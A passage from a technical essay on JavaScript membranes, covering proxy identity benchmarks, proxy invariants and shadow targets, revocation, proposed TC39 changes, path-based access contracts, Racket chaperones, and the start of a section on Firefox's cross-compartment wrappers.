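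Keil and colleagues first tested whether the change slowed programs that use no proxies, using Octane 2.0, a suite of 17 benchmark programs in which a higher score is better. They switched off the engine's optimizing compiler, which they had not adapted. With the simpler compiler, the total score rose from 1594 to 1604 and 1610 for the two versions. With the interpreter alone, it fell from 456 to 447 and 445. They conclude that the effect is not statistically relevant because the differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That is true for the compiler, where the deviation was 23.44 points. For the interpreter, the deviation was 2.68 points, smaller than either drop, so the slowdown of about 2% may well be real.

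The second experiment measured how often opaque proxies would change a program's behaviour. For each function in a benchmark program, it used a variant in which that function's arguments arrived through a membrane, and it counted the comparisons that involved a proxy. Only four of the programs made any such comparisons. The two right-hand columns count comparisons of an object with itself that would wrongly come out as unequal if the proxies were opaque.

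| Program | Comparisons involving a proxy | Wrong unless each object has one wrapper per membrane | Wrong even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBlue | 144,126 | 79,698 | 1,411 |
| RayTrace | 1,075,606 | 352,903 | 0 |
| EarleyBoyer | 87,211 | 18,868 | 6,303 |
| TypeScript | 801,436 | 29,745 | 151,297 |

The middle column is probably the best available evidence for the two maps. Without them, 23% of these comparisons across the four programs would give the wrong result. The maps cannot help with the last column, where a proxy is compared with its bare target or with a proxy from another membrane. Those cases make up 19% of the comparisons in TypeScript. The counts appear to cover all the variants of each program, so they don't measure how likely any single contract is to cause trouble.

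Keil and Thiemann wrote in 2013 that membranes require opaque proxies. By 2015, Keil and colleagues thought transparent proxies would work just as well. They also thought transparent proxies would make every membrane identity-preserving, and that the map from targets to proxies would be needed only to save space. I think they are right about equality, since Bob's `unsubscribe` would succeed. But the membrane would still have to unwrap returning references, or the loop above would again produce 201 layers.

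The case for opaque proxies is that a proxy's handler should not control `===`. Van Cutsem and Miller give two reasons. Programmers rely on `===` to be symmetric and to give the same answer each time, and comparing two objects should not give either one access to the other. Keil and colleagues agree, and the version with a separate constructor is consistent with this because it runs no handler code during a comparison.

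The other argument is that if `a === b`, a program should be able to use `b` in place of `a`. Suppose Carol sends passwords only to an object that equals `vault`. Bob, who has a reference to `vault`, wraps it in a transparent proxy whose handler records everything. Carol's test succeeds, and Bob gets the password. With an opaque proxy, the test fails. Keil and colleagues reply that full substitution is hard even to define in JavaScript, and that they know of no language that requires it of its equality operator. They accept a weaker form, in which the substitute either behaves identically or raises an error. To achieve this, they suggest transparent proxies that run the handler in a sandbox and can only pass on or restrict what the target does. That would probably stop Bob if he could not create unrestricted transparent proxies.

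They still regard JavaScript's choice of opaque proxies as "fully justified", though a poor fit for contracts, and recommend offering both opaque and transparent proxies. JavaScript has kept only the opaque kind.

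## JavaScript Proxies and the invariants they must keep

A membrane has to wrap objects that its programmer has never seen, so it can't rely on caretakers written by hand for each kind of object. For this purpose, JavaScript provides `Proxy`, a built-in constructor for generic wrappers. Before `Proxy` existed, SpiderMonkey had only a non-standard hook that intercepted method calls. Van Cutsem and Miller point out in their 2012 technical report, *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API*, that a wrapper built on this hook could forward calls, but a program that listed the wrapper's properties got those of an empty object.

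### Targets, handlers and traps

`new Proxy(target, handler)` returns a new object, the proxy. The handler is an ordinary object whose methods, called traps, each intercept one kind of operation on the proxy.

```js
const file = { name: "notes.txt" };
const logged = new Proxy(file, {
    get(target, name, receiver) {
        console.log("read", name);
        return Reflect.get(target, name, receiver);
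    }
});

logged.name;              // prints "read name", returns "notes.txt"
logged.name = "b.txt";    // no set trap, so this changes file itself
```

For each trap, the built-in `Reflect` object has a function that performs the normal operation. Ecma International's *Proxy Object Internal Methods and Internal Slots*, a chapter of the language standard, lists 13 traps. Seven deal with properties (reading, writing, defining, deleting, describing, listing and testing for them). Two read and change the prototype, the object from which another object inherits properties. Two more close an object to new properties and test whether it is closed. The last two, `apply` and `construct`, intercept function calls and `new`, and they work only if the target is a function.

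All traps are optional, and an operation without a trap goes straight to the target. This is convenient for a logger, but in a membrane one forgotten trap lets Bob reach the real object.

Proxies have no trap for method calls. JavaScript treats `folder2.open("notes.txt")` as a read of the property `open`, then a call to the function that the read returns. A membrane's `get` trap therefore has to return a wrapped function, whose `apply` trap handles the arguments and the result.

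### Why `Proxy.revocable` is only a caretaker

The language also has a ready-made way to switch a proxy off:

```js
const { proxy: folder2, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(folder, {});
const file = folder2.open("notes.txt");

revoke();
folder2.open("other.txt");   // TypeError
file.read();                 // still works
```

When the program calls `revoke`, the engine sets the proxy's internal references to its target and handler to null, and every later operation on the proxy throws a `TypeError`, according to Ecma International's *ECMAScript® 2024 Language Specification* (2024). A revoked proxy therefore no longer keeps its target in memory, unlike a wrapper that only checks a variable.

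However, `revoke` disables only one proxy. The handler above is empty, so `open` returned the bare file and Bob kept it, which is the same leak the caretaker had. A membrane can use `Proxy.revocable` for each wrapper, but it still needs traps that wrap everything that crosses, and it has to keep every `revoke` function and call each one. A shared variable that every trap checks is simpler.

### From catch-all handlers to direct proxies

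The proxies that Van Cutsem and Miller proposed in 2010 had no target. `Proxy.create(handler, proto)` made an object whose handler determined the results of operations on it, without restriction. Their main purpose was to imitate objects that browsers implement outside JavaScript, such as the elements of a web page.

This freedom conflicted with a feature that JavaScript had gained a year earlier. A programmer can make an object non-extensible, which prevents code from adding properties to it. Individual properties can also be made non-configurable, which prevents code from deleting or redefining them, and non-writable, which prevents code from assigning to them. `Object.freeze` does all of this at once. Other code can then rely on these restrictions, for example by reading a property once and keeping the value. A handler that was free to invent its answers could report that its proxy was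 frozen and still return a different value at every read.

The 2010 design resolved the conflict by ending the interception. `Object.freeze(proxy)` called a trap named `fix`. If the handler refused, the program got an error. If it returned a description of the proxy's properties, the proxy became an ordinary frozen object and the engine never consulted the handler again.

If a membrane refused to freeze a wrapper, Bob could not freeze anything he had borrowed. If it agreed, Alice would lose control of the wrapper, because Bob could keep reading the properties of the frozen `file2` after she had closed the gate. Any wrappers stored in those properties would stop working, however.

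`fix` also applied only to whole objects. In *Proposal: Property fixing* (2011), Eagan showed a handler that silently accepted a request for a fixed property with the value `"bar"`, then returned "whatever I want" when a program read it. Developers who didn't intend to mislead programs had trouble too. The numbered properties in a browser's list of page elements are non-configurable, but Flanagan explained in *May the defineProperty method of a proxy handler throw a TypeError?* that his imitation of such a list had to "lie" and describe them as configurable.

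One suggested solution was to let a proxy fix its properties one at a time. A membrane would then have had to copy an object's non-configurable properties onto each new wrapper, which Van Cutsem (2011), in *Non-configurable properties*, thought would add a lot of complexity to already complex membrane code.

JavaScript adopted direct proxies, a design that gives every proxy a target and checks the traps' results against it. A handler can return any result consistent with the target's guarantees, such as those that come with being frozen. The engine doesn't need to record a proxy's past results, because it can check each new result against the target. A participant in *Object.freezing proxies should freeze or throw?*, a thread on JavaScript's design mailing list, wrote that the designers had deliberately avoided tracking what programs had observed, and had instead tried to make inconsistent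 states unobservable.

### The invariants

These are the rules that matter most for a membrane:

| Trap | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | the target has its own non-configurable, non-writable property of that name | return exactly that property's value |
| `getOwnPropertyDescriptor` | the target has no matching non-configurable property | do not describe the property as non-configurable |
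| `ownKeys` | the target is non-extensible | list exactly the target's own properties |
| `getPrototypeOf` | the target is non-extensible | return the target's own prototype |
| `isExtensible` | always | give the same answer as the target |
| `preventExtensions` | the target is still extensible | do not report success |

If a trap breaks a rule, the engine throws a `TypeError` instead of returning the trap's result. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, enforces the `get` rule with a few lines of code that run after the trap returns. The code looks up the property on the target and, if it is non-configurable and non-writable, compares its value with the trap's result.

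The rules for `get` apply only to an object's own properties. A frozen object can inherit from one that is not frozen, so a `get` trap may return anything for a property that the frozen target does not itself have.

The invariants restrict only the results that a trap returns. A trap can always throw, whatever the state of its target, so Alice can revoke access to a frozen object as easily as to any other.

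### How a frozen object breaks a simple membrane

Suppose the real file is frozen and has a reference to its folder. The membrane wraps it in the obvious way, using the function `cross`, which wraps objects, unwraps returning ones and leaves data alone. (The examples from here on omit the check of Alice's switch.)

```js
const file = Object.freeze({ name: "notes.txt", parent: folder });

const file2 = new Proxy(file, {
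    get(target, name) {
        return cross(Reflect.get(target, name));
    }
});

file2.name;     // "notes.txt"
file2.parent;   // TypeError
```

Reading `name` works because `cross` returns the string unchanged. For `parent`, the trap returns the wrapper `folder2`, but the target's `parent` property is non-configurable and non-writable, and its value is `folder`. The engine throws an error because `folder2` and `folder` are different objects.

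The handler has no correct value to return, because the invariant requires the original `folder` and the membrane must keep Bob from getting it. This conflict arises from an ordinary property read, on an object that someone on the other side had frozen.

### The shadow target

The solution is to give the proxy a shadow target, a dummy object that belongs to the membrane, while the handler holds the real object separately. The engine checks the traps' results against the shadow, and the membrane can put wrappers on the shadow.

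```js
function wrapObject(real) {
    const shadow = {};
    return new Proxy(shadow, {
        get(shadow, name) {
            return cross(Reflect.get(real, name));
        },
        isExtensible(shadow) {
            if (Reflect.isExtensible(real)) return true;
            lock(shadow, real);
            return false;
        },
        // ... and the other traps
    });
}

function lock(shadow, real) {
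    for (const name of Reflect.ownKeys(real)) {
        const d = Reflect.getOwnPropertyDescriptor(real, name);
        if ("value" in d) {
            d.value = cross(d.value);
        } else {
            d.get = cross(d.get);
            d.set = cross(d.set);
        }
        Reflect.defineProperty(shadow, name, d);
    }
    Reflect.setPrototypeOf(shadow, cross(Reflect.getPrototypeOf(real)));
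    Reflect.preventExtensions(shadow);
}
```

While the shadow is empty, it has promised nothing, so `file2.parent` can return `folder2` without an error. The membrane has to fill the shadow only when Bob asks a question whose answer is a promise. Suppose he calls `Object.isFrozen(file2)` and then reads the parent:

1. The engine runs the `isExtensible` trap. The real file is non-extensible, so `lock` copies its properties to the shadow with the same attributes. `name` stays a string, and `parent` now contains `folder2`.
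2. `lock` gives the shadow a wrapped prototype and closes it to new properties. The trap returns `false`, which agrees with the shadow.
3. The engine lists the properties and asks for a description of each. The handler describes them as non-configurable and non-writable, the shadow agrees, and `Object.isFrozen` returns `true`.
4. Bob reads `file2.parent`. The trap returns `folder2`, the engine finds `folder2` on the shadow, and the read succeeds.

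`cross` uses its weak maps to return the same wrapper for the same object every time. Step 4 depends on this, because a membrane that created a new wrapper at each crossing would fail its own check.

If Bob calls `Object.freeze(file2)` on a file that isn't frozen yet, the call runs the `preventExtensions` trap and then redefines each property. The membrane can freeze the real file and lock the shadow to match, or it can refuse, which makes Bob's call throw.

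### What shadows cost

Every wrapper now needs a second object, its shadow. In the 2012 mailing-list exchange *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf*, David Bruant objected that wrapping a fully frozen graph would take twice as much memory. Van Cutsem conceded that the extra allocation "sucks" but thought Bruant had overstated it. He pointed out that only objects that cross the membrane need a shadow, and that the shadow of an object containing a huge array holds a wrapper for the array, not a copy. Bruant accepted this.

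The amount of code is harder to reduce. Vincent (2017), in *Help wanted*, asked the mailing list about a failure in his library, es7-membrane. Inside the membrane, a constructor's `prototype` property and the prototype of a frozen object it had made were the same object. In his reduced test, which left out shadow targets, the two were unequal when compared through the proxies. Jason Orendorff replied that each proxy needed a third object, and that Vincent would have to write every handler method because "none of the defaults do the right thing anymore". Vincent had already tried this fix in the full library, where it broke another test, and he concluded that his own handling of prototypes had been wrong.

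If a proxy's target is a shadow, a missing trap makes the program misbehave but doesn't leak anything from inside the membrane. For example, a missing `getPrototypeOf` trap gives Bob the shadow's prototype, and a missing `set` trap writes his value to the shadow. If the target were the real file, the missing `getPrototypeOf` trap would give him the file's unwrapped prototype.

Some details are easy to get wrong even with every trap in place:

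- The shadow has to be the right kind of object. A function needs a function as its shadow, or the `apply` trap never runs, and `Array.isArray(file2)` returns `true` only if the shadow is an array.
- An ordinary JavaScript function has a non-configurable `prototype` property, but arrow functions and methods have none. With the wrong kind of function as its shadow, the `ownKeys` trap has to list a property that the real function lacks.
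- A locked shadow can go out of date. A non-extensible object can still lose properties, and if code on the inside deletes one, the membrane has to delete it from the shadow before it next lists the names.

### The prototype lookup that looked like a leak

Bruant had started the 2012 exchange because he thought he had found a hole in the membrane. When Bob called `Object.getPrototypeOf(file2)`, the rules at the time required the call to return the real target's prototype, so Bob seemed to get an unwrapped reference to an object inside the membrane.

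Van Cutsem answered that this was the frozen-property problem in another form. A membrane that wraps every prototype it returns does not leak, because the engine rejects the wrapper and throws an error. He ran Bruant's example and got the error. Bruant admitted he had forgotten this but objected that "leak or throw" was not a practical choice. Van Cutsem offered the shadow target as a third option.

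Bruant then suggested relaxing the rule so that a trap could return a proxy for the expected object, as long as the proxy's chain of targets led back to the original. Racket already did this for chaperones, its equivalent of proxies. But two reads of a frozen property could then return two different proxies for the same object. Miller pointed out that much JavaScript code, including `indexOf`, `switch` and weak maps, depends on stable identity and would break when someone added a membrane. On this view, the rule exists to keep the answer the same, and a shadow target satisfies it without exposing anything. That seems right for membranes, since Bob never sees the original and has no use for a guarantee about it.

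The rule turned out to be too strict in another respect. In *Implementing membranes using proxies*, Zbarsky (2013) was working out how to write Firefox's own wrappers as JavaScript proxies, and noticed that the engine checked the prototype even if the target was extensible. An extensible object can change its prototype at any time, so the check didn't protect any guarantee. Van Cutsem called it a remnant of an earlier design, and the mailing list agreed to drop it for extensible targets. A membrane can now leave the shadow's prototype alone until the real object becomes non-extensible, which may never happen.

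Bruant concluded that a membrane would not need shadows if the code using it never made objects non-extensible. Miller thought a membrane for such a restricted language was "a useless exercise", and Zbarsky confirmed that web pages are expected to be able to freeze objects from other pages.

### Notification proxies

Miller had meanwhile been working on notification proxies, an alternative that needed no checks. The engine would call a trap before an operation, ignore the trap's return value, and then carry out the operation on the target. The result would always be consistent with the target because it came from the target. To change the result, a handler would have to change the target first.

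In *On notification proxies*, Tobin-Hochstadt (2013) argued that this would save very little running time. He had worked on Racket's chaperones, which check their results in a similar way. In real programs, the checks never took more than 1% of the running time, even when chaperones as a whole took more than half. Racket programs also use far more immutable data than JavaScript programs, so they should trigger more checks. He also argued that programmers would have to learn a tricky pattern, that every wrapper that changes results would need a shadow target, and that notification proxies would be harder for engines to optimize. In Racket, simple compiler support had made sorting a chaperoned array 4.5 times faster.

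Bruant disagreed about the saving. After most traps, the engine has to look up the property on the target to learn that no rule applies. Most traps end by forwarding to the target, so the engine compares the target's answer with itself. He did not want to accept that overhead, "even 0.5%". A month later, he conceded the point about shadows. Without one, a membrane would have to put a wrapped value on the real target before every read and remove it afterwards.

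Van Cutsem defended notification proxies on different grounds, mainly that nobody would have to write down the invariants and risk forgetting a crucial one. Later events support him to some extent. Shvayka (2019), in *Three checks are missing in Proxy internal methods*, reported that WebKit lacked three checks that the standard had gained after its first version of proxies. One stops a proxy from reporting that it has deleted a property that still exists on a non-extensible target.

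JavaScript kept direct proxies, and notification proxies would probably have been worse for membranes. A membrane needs shadows under either design, but with direct proxies it can leave most of them empty, whereas with notification proxies it would have to write to the shadow at every read.

### Where wrappers remain distinguishable

Van Cutsem and Miller wrote in 2012 that Bob could not tell a caretaker's proxy from the real Carol as long as he had no other reference to her. This is true for plain objects but not for objects with hidden state that no trap covers.

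Built-in objects such as `Map` and `Date` keep their contents in internal slots, which are fields that only the engine can read. A proxy for a `Map` has no such slot:

```js
const map2 = new Proxy(new Map(), {});
map2.get("note");   // TypeError
```

Reading `get` returns the built-in method, but the method then runs with `map2` as `this` and finds no map data there. Private fields, which JavaScript classes declare with a `#`, behave the same way. In a console transcript from *Make private properties and proxy work together (RETRACTED)*, a thread on a forum for language proposals, a method that reads a private field works on an object but throws on its proxy.

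A membrane fixes the usual case by unwrapping `this`, as it does for private data kept in separate tables. It can't do so if Bob uses his own copy of the method, because `Map.prototype.get.call(map2, "note")` runs entirely on his side. That call throws, although it would work on a real `Map` from another web page, so Bob can tell that `map2` is wrapped. This gives him no extra access, but a library that makes the same call on a wrapped `Map` passed as an argument will fail.

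Private fields can also get past the traps in the other direction. A class can attach one to an existing object if its parent's constructor returns that object:

```js
class Returner {
    constructor(obj) { return obj; }
}
class Tagger extends Returner {
    #tag = "seen";
    static read(obj) { return obj.#tag; }
}

new Tagger(file2);
Tagger.read(file2);   // "seen"
```

No trap runs, and the engine attaches the field to the proxy itself, even if `file2` is frozen or Alice has closed the gate.

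### Proposed changes

TC39, the committee that develops the JavaScript standard, is working on this last behaviour. Its draft *Disallow Adding New Private Fields to Non-extensible Objects* (2026), dated October 7, 2026, requires engines to check whether an object is extensible before adding a private field, and to throw a `TypeError` if it is not. The draft is at stage 3, which means the committee considers the design ready for engines to implement. It was at stage 2.7 in spring 2025, according to Igalia (2025), a company that works on browser engines.

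The change affects proxies because the test runs the `isExtensible` trap. A membrane could then intervene for the first time when Bob tags a wrapper. `new Tagger(file2)` would fail if the file were frozen, and also after revocation if the trap checks the switch.

A more far-reaching proposal is TC39's *Stabilize, and other integrity traits*, with Miller among its sponsors. In an April 2026 copy, it was at stage 1, meaning that the committee had agreed only to explore the problem. It does not appear in a June 2026 copy of TC39's *ECMAScript proposals*, which lists everything at stage 2 or above.

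The proposal concerns code that a frozen proxy can still run. Suppose a function checks that its argument is frozen plain data, then reads a property of it while the function's own data is briefly inconsistent, for example halfway through relinking a list. If the argument is a proxy, the read runs the proxy's `get` trap, which can call the function again before the data is consistent. The invariants guarantee the value of the read but do not stop the trap from running other code. JavaScript has no test for proxies, and Miller and his co-sponsors do not want to add one because it would let code detect membranes.

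They would instead let a program make a frozen object non-trapping. A proxy whose target is non-trapping would behave as if its handler had no traps. The code change *feat(ses,pass-style): use non-trapping integrity trait for safety* (erights, 2024), which Miller submitted under his user name, would use an emulation of this trait in the library for Hardened JavaScript, a safer subset of the language.

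For a membrane, this would remove the remaining control over a frozen wrapper, the ability to throw. If Bob made `file2` non-trapping, the engine would read `file2.parent` directly from the shadow, even after Alice closed the gate. He would get only `folder2`, whose traps would still refuse him. But if he had made `folder2` non-trapping as well, he could read its fixed properties too, and calls to non-trapping functions would go to the shadow functions. A membrane could refuse the new trait, as the proposal allows, but Bob could then not pass his wrappers to any function that requires non-trapping arguments. It could instead accept the trait and use shadow functions that check the switch and forward the call themselves. Alice could then still revoke every call, and Bob would keep only constant data that he could have copied while he had access.

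## Restricting authority instead of cutting it off

While Alice's switch is off, every wrapper blocks every operation, which is the crudest policy a membrane can apply. The same traps can apply finer rules because they run before an operation reaches the real object. Each trap can check the operation, the object and the arguments, then forward the operation, change it or throw. This lets Alice attenuate her authority, which means passing on a weaker form of it.

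### Read-only access to everything reachable

Suppose Bob may look at Alice's folder but not change it. A handler that refuses every kind of change protects one object:

```js
const refuse = () => { throw new TypeError("read-only"); };
const readOnly = {
    set: refuse, defineProperty: refuse, deleteProperty: refuse,
    setPrototypeOf: refuse, preventExtensions: refuse
};

const view = new Proxy(folder, readOnly);
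view.label = "x";          // TypeError
view.index.label = "x";    // changes the real index
```

The handler has no `get` trap, so reading `view.index` gives Bob the bare index object. A read-only membrane adds the trap from the last section:

```js
function wrapReadOnly(real) {
    return new Proxy({}, {
        ...readOnly,
        get(shadow, name) { return cross(Reflect.get(real, name)); }
        // ... and the other traps
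    });
}
```

If `cross` uses `wrapReadOnly` for every object that goes out to Bob, `view.index` is read-only, and so is anything he reaches from it. KeyKOS's sense key did the same for keys. The rule should normally apply only to objects going out to Bob, because if he passes the folder a buffer to fill, the folder's wrapper for that buffer has to accept writes.

Method calls are harder to restrict, because `view.rename("x")` runs inside the membrane with the real folder as `this`. The method's assignments don't go through a wrapper, so no trap can block them. Alice therefore has to list the methods that are safe to call, or block all calls.

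DecentJS, the sandbox that Keil and Thiemann describe in *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript*, turns a function back into source text and redefines it inside the sandbox, so that the function's own assignments also go through proxies. This doesn't work for built-in functions such as those of `Math`, which have no JavaScript source. Keil and Thiemann chose to trust these functions, since most have no side effects.

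### Allowlists, private changes and counters

An allowlist exposes only certain properties of an object. The traps that list, describe and test for properties have to apply the same list as `get`, or Bob will find names he can't read. Shadow targets let the membrane hide properties even when the object is frozen. The membrane copies only the allowed properties to the shadow before making it non-extensible, and the engine checks the traps' results only against the shadow.

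A membrane can also give Bob properties that the real object lacks. When sandboxed code writes a value, DecentJS stores it on a private object that belongs to the sandbox, and later reads check that object before the real one. Keil and Thiemann call the private object a shadow object, but unlike an ordinary shadow target, it holds the sandbox's changes. In their example, a function replaces the value at each node of a three-node tree with the node's height. The tree then prints as `0, 1, 0` inside the sandbox and still prints as `0, 0, 0` outside it.

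DecentJS also records every read and write, so the host program can inspect the changes and commit them or roll them back. One sandbox can recompute the values in a tree and another can add a branch to it without a conflict. If the first sandbox then recomputes the values again, it reads the field the second changed, and DecentJS reports a conflict.

Limits on use need state that outlives a single call. For a limit of 100 calls, every `apply` trap can run the same function:

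```js
let left = 100;
function spend() {
    if (left === 0) throw new Error("limit reached");
    left -= 1;
}
```

Like Miller's `enabled`, the variable has to belong to the whole membrane. If each wrapper had its own counter, Bob would get another 100 calls with every file he opened. A rate limit works the same way, with a timer that refills `left`.

### Rules that depend on the path

A policy can also depend on how Bob reached an object. Keil and Thiemann call the rules in *Efficient Dynamic Access Analysis Using JavaScript Proxies* access permission contracts. Each is a pattern for the chains of properties that code may follow from a starting object. One of their examples is an old flaw in Gmail, fixed in 2006. A web page could ask Google's server for the user's contacts, and the reply called a function of the page's choosing with the contacts as its argument. They propose this contract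 for the argument:

```
(Success.@ + Errors.?*) + Body.Contacts.?.Name
```

A dot moves to the next property, `+` separates alternatives, `?` matches any property, and `*` allows any number of repetitions. Code may read every property along an allowed path, and may also write the last one unless the path ends in `@`.

When the function reads a property, the membrane computes which paths are still allowed from there. The wrapper around the result then enforces this set of paths, called the contract's derivative with respect to that property.

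| Expression | Contract for what follows | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| `contacts.Body` | `Contacts.?.Name` | read |
| `contacts.Body.Contacts` | `?.Name` | read |
| `contacts.Body.Contacts[0]` | `Name` | read |
| `contacts.Body.Contacts[0].Name` | the empty path | read and write |
| `contacts.Body.Contacts[0].Email` | no path at all | none |

The function can collect names but cannot read the email addresses or the authentication token that are also in the reply. The fourth row shows how easy it is to grant too much. Under Keil and Thiemann's rules, the contract also lets the function overwrite names. A read-only contract would end in `Name.@`.

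Path contracts were designed to restrict what a function does with its arguments, and they are weaker when Bob calls methods. In the paper's formal rules, a call through a wrapper wraps the arguments but returns the result unchanged, so if `folder.getIndex()` returned an object from the folder's private state, Bob would get it unwrapped. A membrane that uses path contracts to restrict Bob also needs a rule for results.

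Derivatives can track the order of events as well as paths. Disney, Flanagan and McCarthy proposed temporal higher-order contracts, which can forbid, for example, using a file after closing it. *Automating Abstract Interpretation of Abstract Machines* (2015) gives a semantics in which the monitor holds a pattern of permitted events and takes its derivative at each step. Path contracts keep the remaining pattern in each wrapper, but with temporal contracts all the wrappers concerned have to share it, as they share the counter.

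### Membranes that only watch

A membrane can record what crosses it without forbidding anything. Some user-interface frameworks use one to track which data a component reads while drawing itself, so they can redraw it when the data changes. JSConTest2, Keil and Thiemann's implementation of path contracts, has an Observer Mode that logs violations and lets the program continue. The wrappers can still change the result when the program compares references with `===`, so Keil and Thiemann's description of the mode as leaving the program's meaning unchanged is not strictly true.

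Watching can cost far more than restricting. Keil and Thiemann put a contract that forbids everything on frequently used objects in a set of benchmark programs, so that every access was a violation. These are the running times for three of them in 2013:

| Program | No contracts | Contract checks | Checks and recorded paths | Everything, including the written log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 18.6 min | 22.5 min |
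| RayTrace | 2.3 s | 1.6 min | 1.1 h | 1.2 h |
| Crypto | 4.4 s | 2.6 min | 2.5 h | 4.2 h |

Wrapping objects in proxies that only forwarded operations added no measurable overhead here. In Crypto and RayTrace, the contract was on the main interface object, which explains the slow checks. The log for Crypto was more than 5 GB. Alice would do better to log the few operations she cares about than every property read.

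The log also cannot track what Bob does with data such as a string once he has read it, because JavaScript can wrap only objects. *Virtual Values for Language Extension* (Austin, Disney and Flanagan, 2011) proposed proxies for all values, including numbers, with traps for operations such as addition. The paper used them to build taint tracking, which marks a value as suspect and carries the mark over to anything a program computes from it. JavaScript has not adopted these proxies.

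### Contracts and blame

Bertrand Meyer introduced software contracts, which are conditions that a program checks where two components meet, for example that an argument is a number. Checking them is harder when the components exchange functions. *Higher-Order Symbolic Execution via Contracts* (2011) gives the example of a module that offers `dbl`, which takes a function from even numbers to even numbers and applies it twice. A caller breaks the contract by passing in a function that returns 7.

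No general procedure can decide, when `dbl` receives the function, whether it will always return even numbers, so the contract wraps the function and checks each result. A failed check occurs during a call that `dbl` made, but `dbl`'s caller is at fault for supplying the function. Findler and Felleisen introduced blame to identify the right party in such cases.

A membrane already has the information it needs to assign blame, since each wrapper stands between two known sides and the side that supplied a value is responsible for it. If the folder calls Bob's listener with a malformed report, the membrane blames the folder, even though the call was to Bob's object. If the listener returns something it shouldn't, the membrane blames Bob, and Alice knows whose access to revoke.

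Arrays also need checks after they arrive, because other code may change them later. *Chaperones and Impersonators* (Strickland, Tobin-Hochstadt and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a Racket function that replaces the numbers in a caller's array with running totals. The contract blames the caller if the function reads a non-number, and blames the function's own module if it writes one.

In timings of six Racket programs, contract checking added between 2% and 96% to the running time. Programmers can reduce this overhead by using fewer or less precise contracts, as *Fine-Grained, Language-Based Access Control for Database-Backed Applications* (2019) notes about a database-access contract system also built on Racket.

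### How much should a wrapper be allowed to change?

Van Cutsem has concluded from experience that membranes work best when their rules filter what crosses or stop the program, and worst when they replace the values being exchanged. Racket's designers built this distinction into the language, so his conclusion can be tested there.

Racket has two kinds of wrapper. An impersonator may return any value in place of the real one. A chaperone must return the real value or a chaperone of it, or raise an error, though it may also have side effects such as printing. The run-time system checks every replacement a chaperone makes. It also forbids impersonators of immutable values, because redirecting reads arbitrarily "amounts to mutation", according to Racket's *Impersonators and Chaperones*.

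Strickland and colleagues show what goes wrong without this limit. A graphics library's constructor rejects any widget whose parent is not itself a widget. The library's `widget-root` function relies on this and climbs from parent to parent without checking again. If another module wraps a widget so that its parent appears as an opaque token, `widget-root` crashes inside the library, even though the library's code is correct. With a chaperone, the function would get either the real parent, possibly wrapped, or a clear error.

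They also prove a theorem about a small model of Racket with functions and arrays. If a program with chaperones finishes with a value, and the wrappers' code never modifies the main program's arrays, then the same program without chaperones finishes with an equivalent value. Someone reading the main program can therefore ignore the chaperones when working out its answer, and needs to consider them only as a reason it might stop before producing one. However, the model has no test for identity. In real Racket a wrapper is `equal?` to its target but not `eq?`, so a program that uses `eq?` can still behave differently.

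Enforcing the limit takes little time. Checking the replacements added at most 1% to the running time of the six programs, the figure Tobin-Hochstadt gave JavaScript's designers. For a numerical program that read wrapped arrays about 41 million times, it added 4%.

A revocable membrane needs only chaperones, since its wrappers either behave like their targets or fail. Strickland and colleagues wrote one that raises an error for any kind of value it doesn't know how to wrap. But a chaperone can't replace a returning wrapper with the original, because the original is not a chaperone of its own wrapper and would fail the check. The restriction that makes wrappers predictable therefore prevents unwrapping, one of the two ways to stop layers from piling up.

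The evidence is strongest for rules that stop the program when it breaks them. Filters are less safe than they look because they let the program continue with missing data. JSConTest2's Protector Mode returns `undefined` for a forbidden read and silently drops a forbidden write. A program that loads a contact, gets `undefined` for the email address and saves the record could erase the address. A chaperone could not replace the real value with `undefined` and would have to raise an error.

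Some useful wrappers have to replace values. Strickland and colleagues use impersonators to present a mail server as a local table. The table holds placeholders, and looking up a mailbox downloads its messages. This works because no other code relies on the placeholders. DecentJS also gives sandboxed code values that differ from the real ones, but the host then needs DecentJS's conflict detection to reconcile the two versions. Browser membranes in production also replace some functions outright, as a later section describes. Replacement seems reasonable where the wrapper is the only source of the value, but risky where code on both sides has to agree about it.

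### One object, two policies

Policies that depend on the path conflict with the rule that each object has one cached wrapper. Keil and Thiemann give a short example:

```js
const ch = { c: 42 };
const root = permit("a.@ + b.c", { a: ch, b: ch });
```

Bob may not read anything inside `ch` through `root.a`, but he may read and write `c` through `root.b`. An ordinary cache applies the policy of whichever path he takes first. If he reads `root.b` first, `root.a` returns the same wrapper and lets him change `c`.

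JSConTest2 creates a separate wrapper for each path, so both policies hold, but `root.a === root.b` is false. The 2013 paper reports that this affected none of the programs tested, though a later experiment with transparent proxies found comparisons involving wrappers in three benchmarks with the same names as programs in that test. In their paper on proxy identity, Keil and Thiemann consider giving programs a function such as `Proxy.isEqual` that compares the objects inside wrappers, or changing `===` to do so and adding new operators for code that needs to tell wrappers apart. The first option requires rewriting every comparison in the program, including those in code generated at run time.

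The alternative is to merge the policies into one wrapper that permits only what both allow. JSConTest2 does this by merging nested proxies, which prevents code from gaining permissions on an object by moving it to a different path. Suppose Bob may write to `x.a` and to `x.a.b`, but may only read `x.b.b`. He assigns `x.a = x.b` and then tries to change `x.a.b`. The membrane has stored his read-only wrapper at `x.a`, and reading it back combines both rules, so the write fails. If a membrane with path policies unwrapped the reference on assignment, it would store the bare object, and Bob would get it back with write access.

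Merging has its own problem when two paths lead to the same bare object. In the example with `ch`, the two rules have nothing in common, so Bob could change `root.b.c` until he read `root.a`, and would then lose access to `c`. Keil and Thiemann call such a merge potentially unintuitive, but it only ever reduces access. Permitting whatever either path allows is worse. If Bob had given `root.a` to Ted, then Bob's later reading of `root.b` would widen Ted's access too, since both hold the same wrapper.

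For security, it is probably best to avoid the conflict by making the policy depend only on the object and the side that receives it. One wrapper per object is then enough, however Bob reached the object. If Ted should have less access than Bob, Ted becomes a separate side with his own wrappers. Path contracts still suit tree-shaped data, such as the Gmail reply, where only one path leads to each object.

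## Cross-compartment wrappers and Xray vision in Firefox

When a reference crosses a boundary in Firefox's membrane, the browser picks one of a few kinds of wrapper, based almost entirely on the privileges of the code receiving the reference and those of the object's owner. This is probably the oldest membrane in wide use. Mozilla built it in C++ inside the browser and shipped the first version in Firefox 4 in March 2011, years before JavaScript had a standard `Proxy`.

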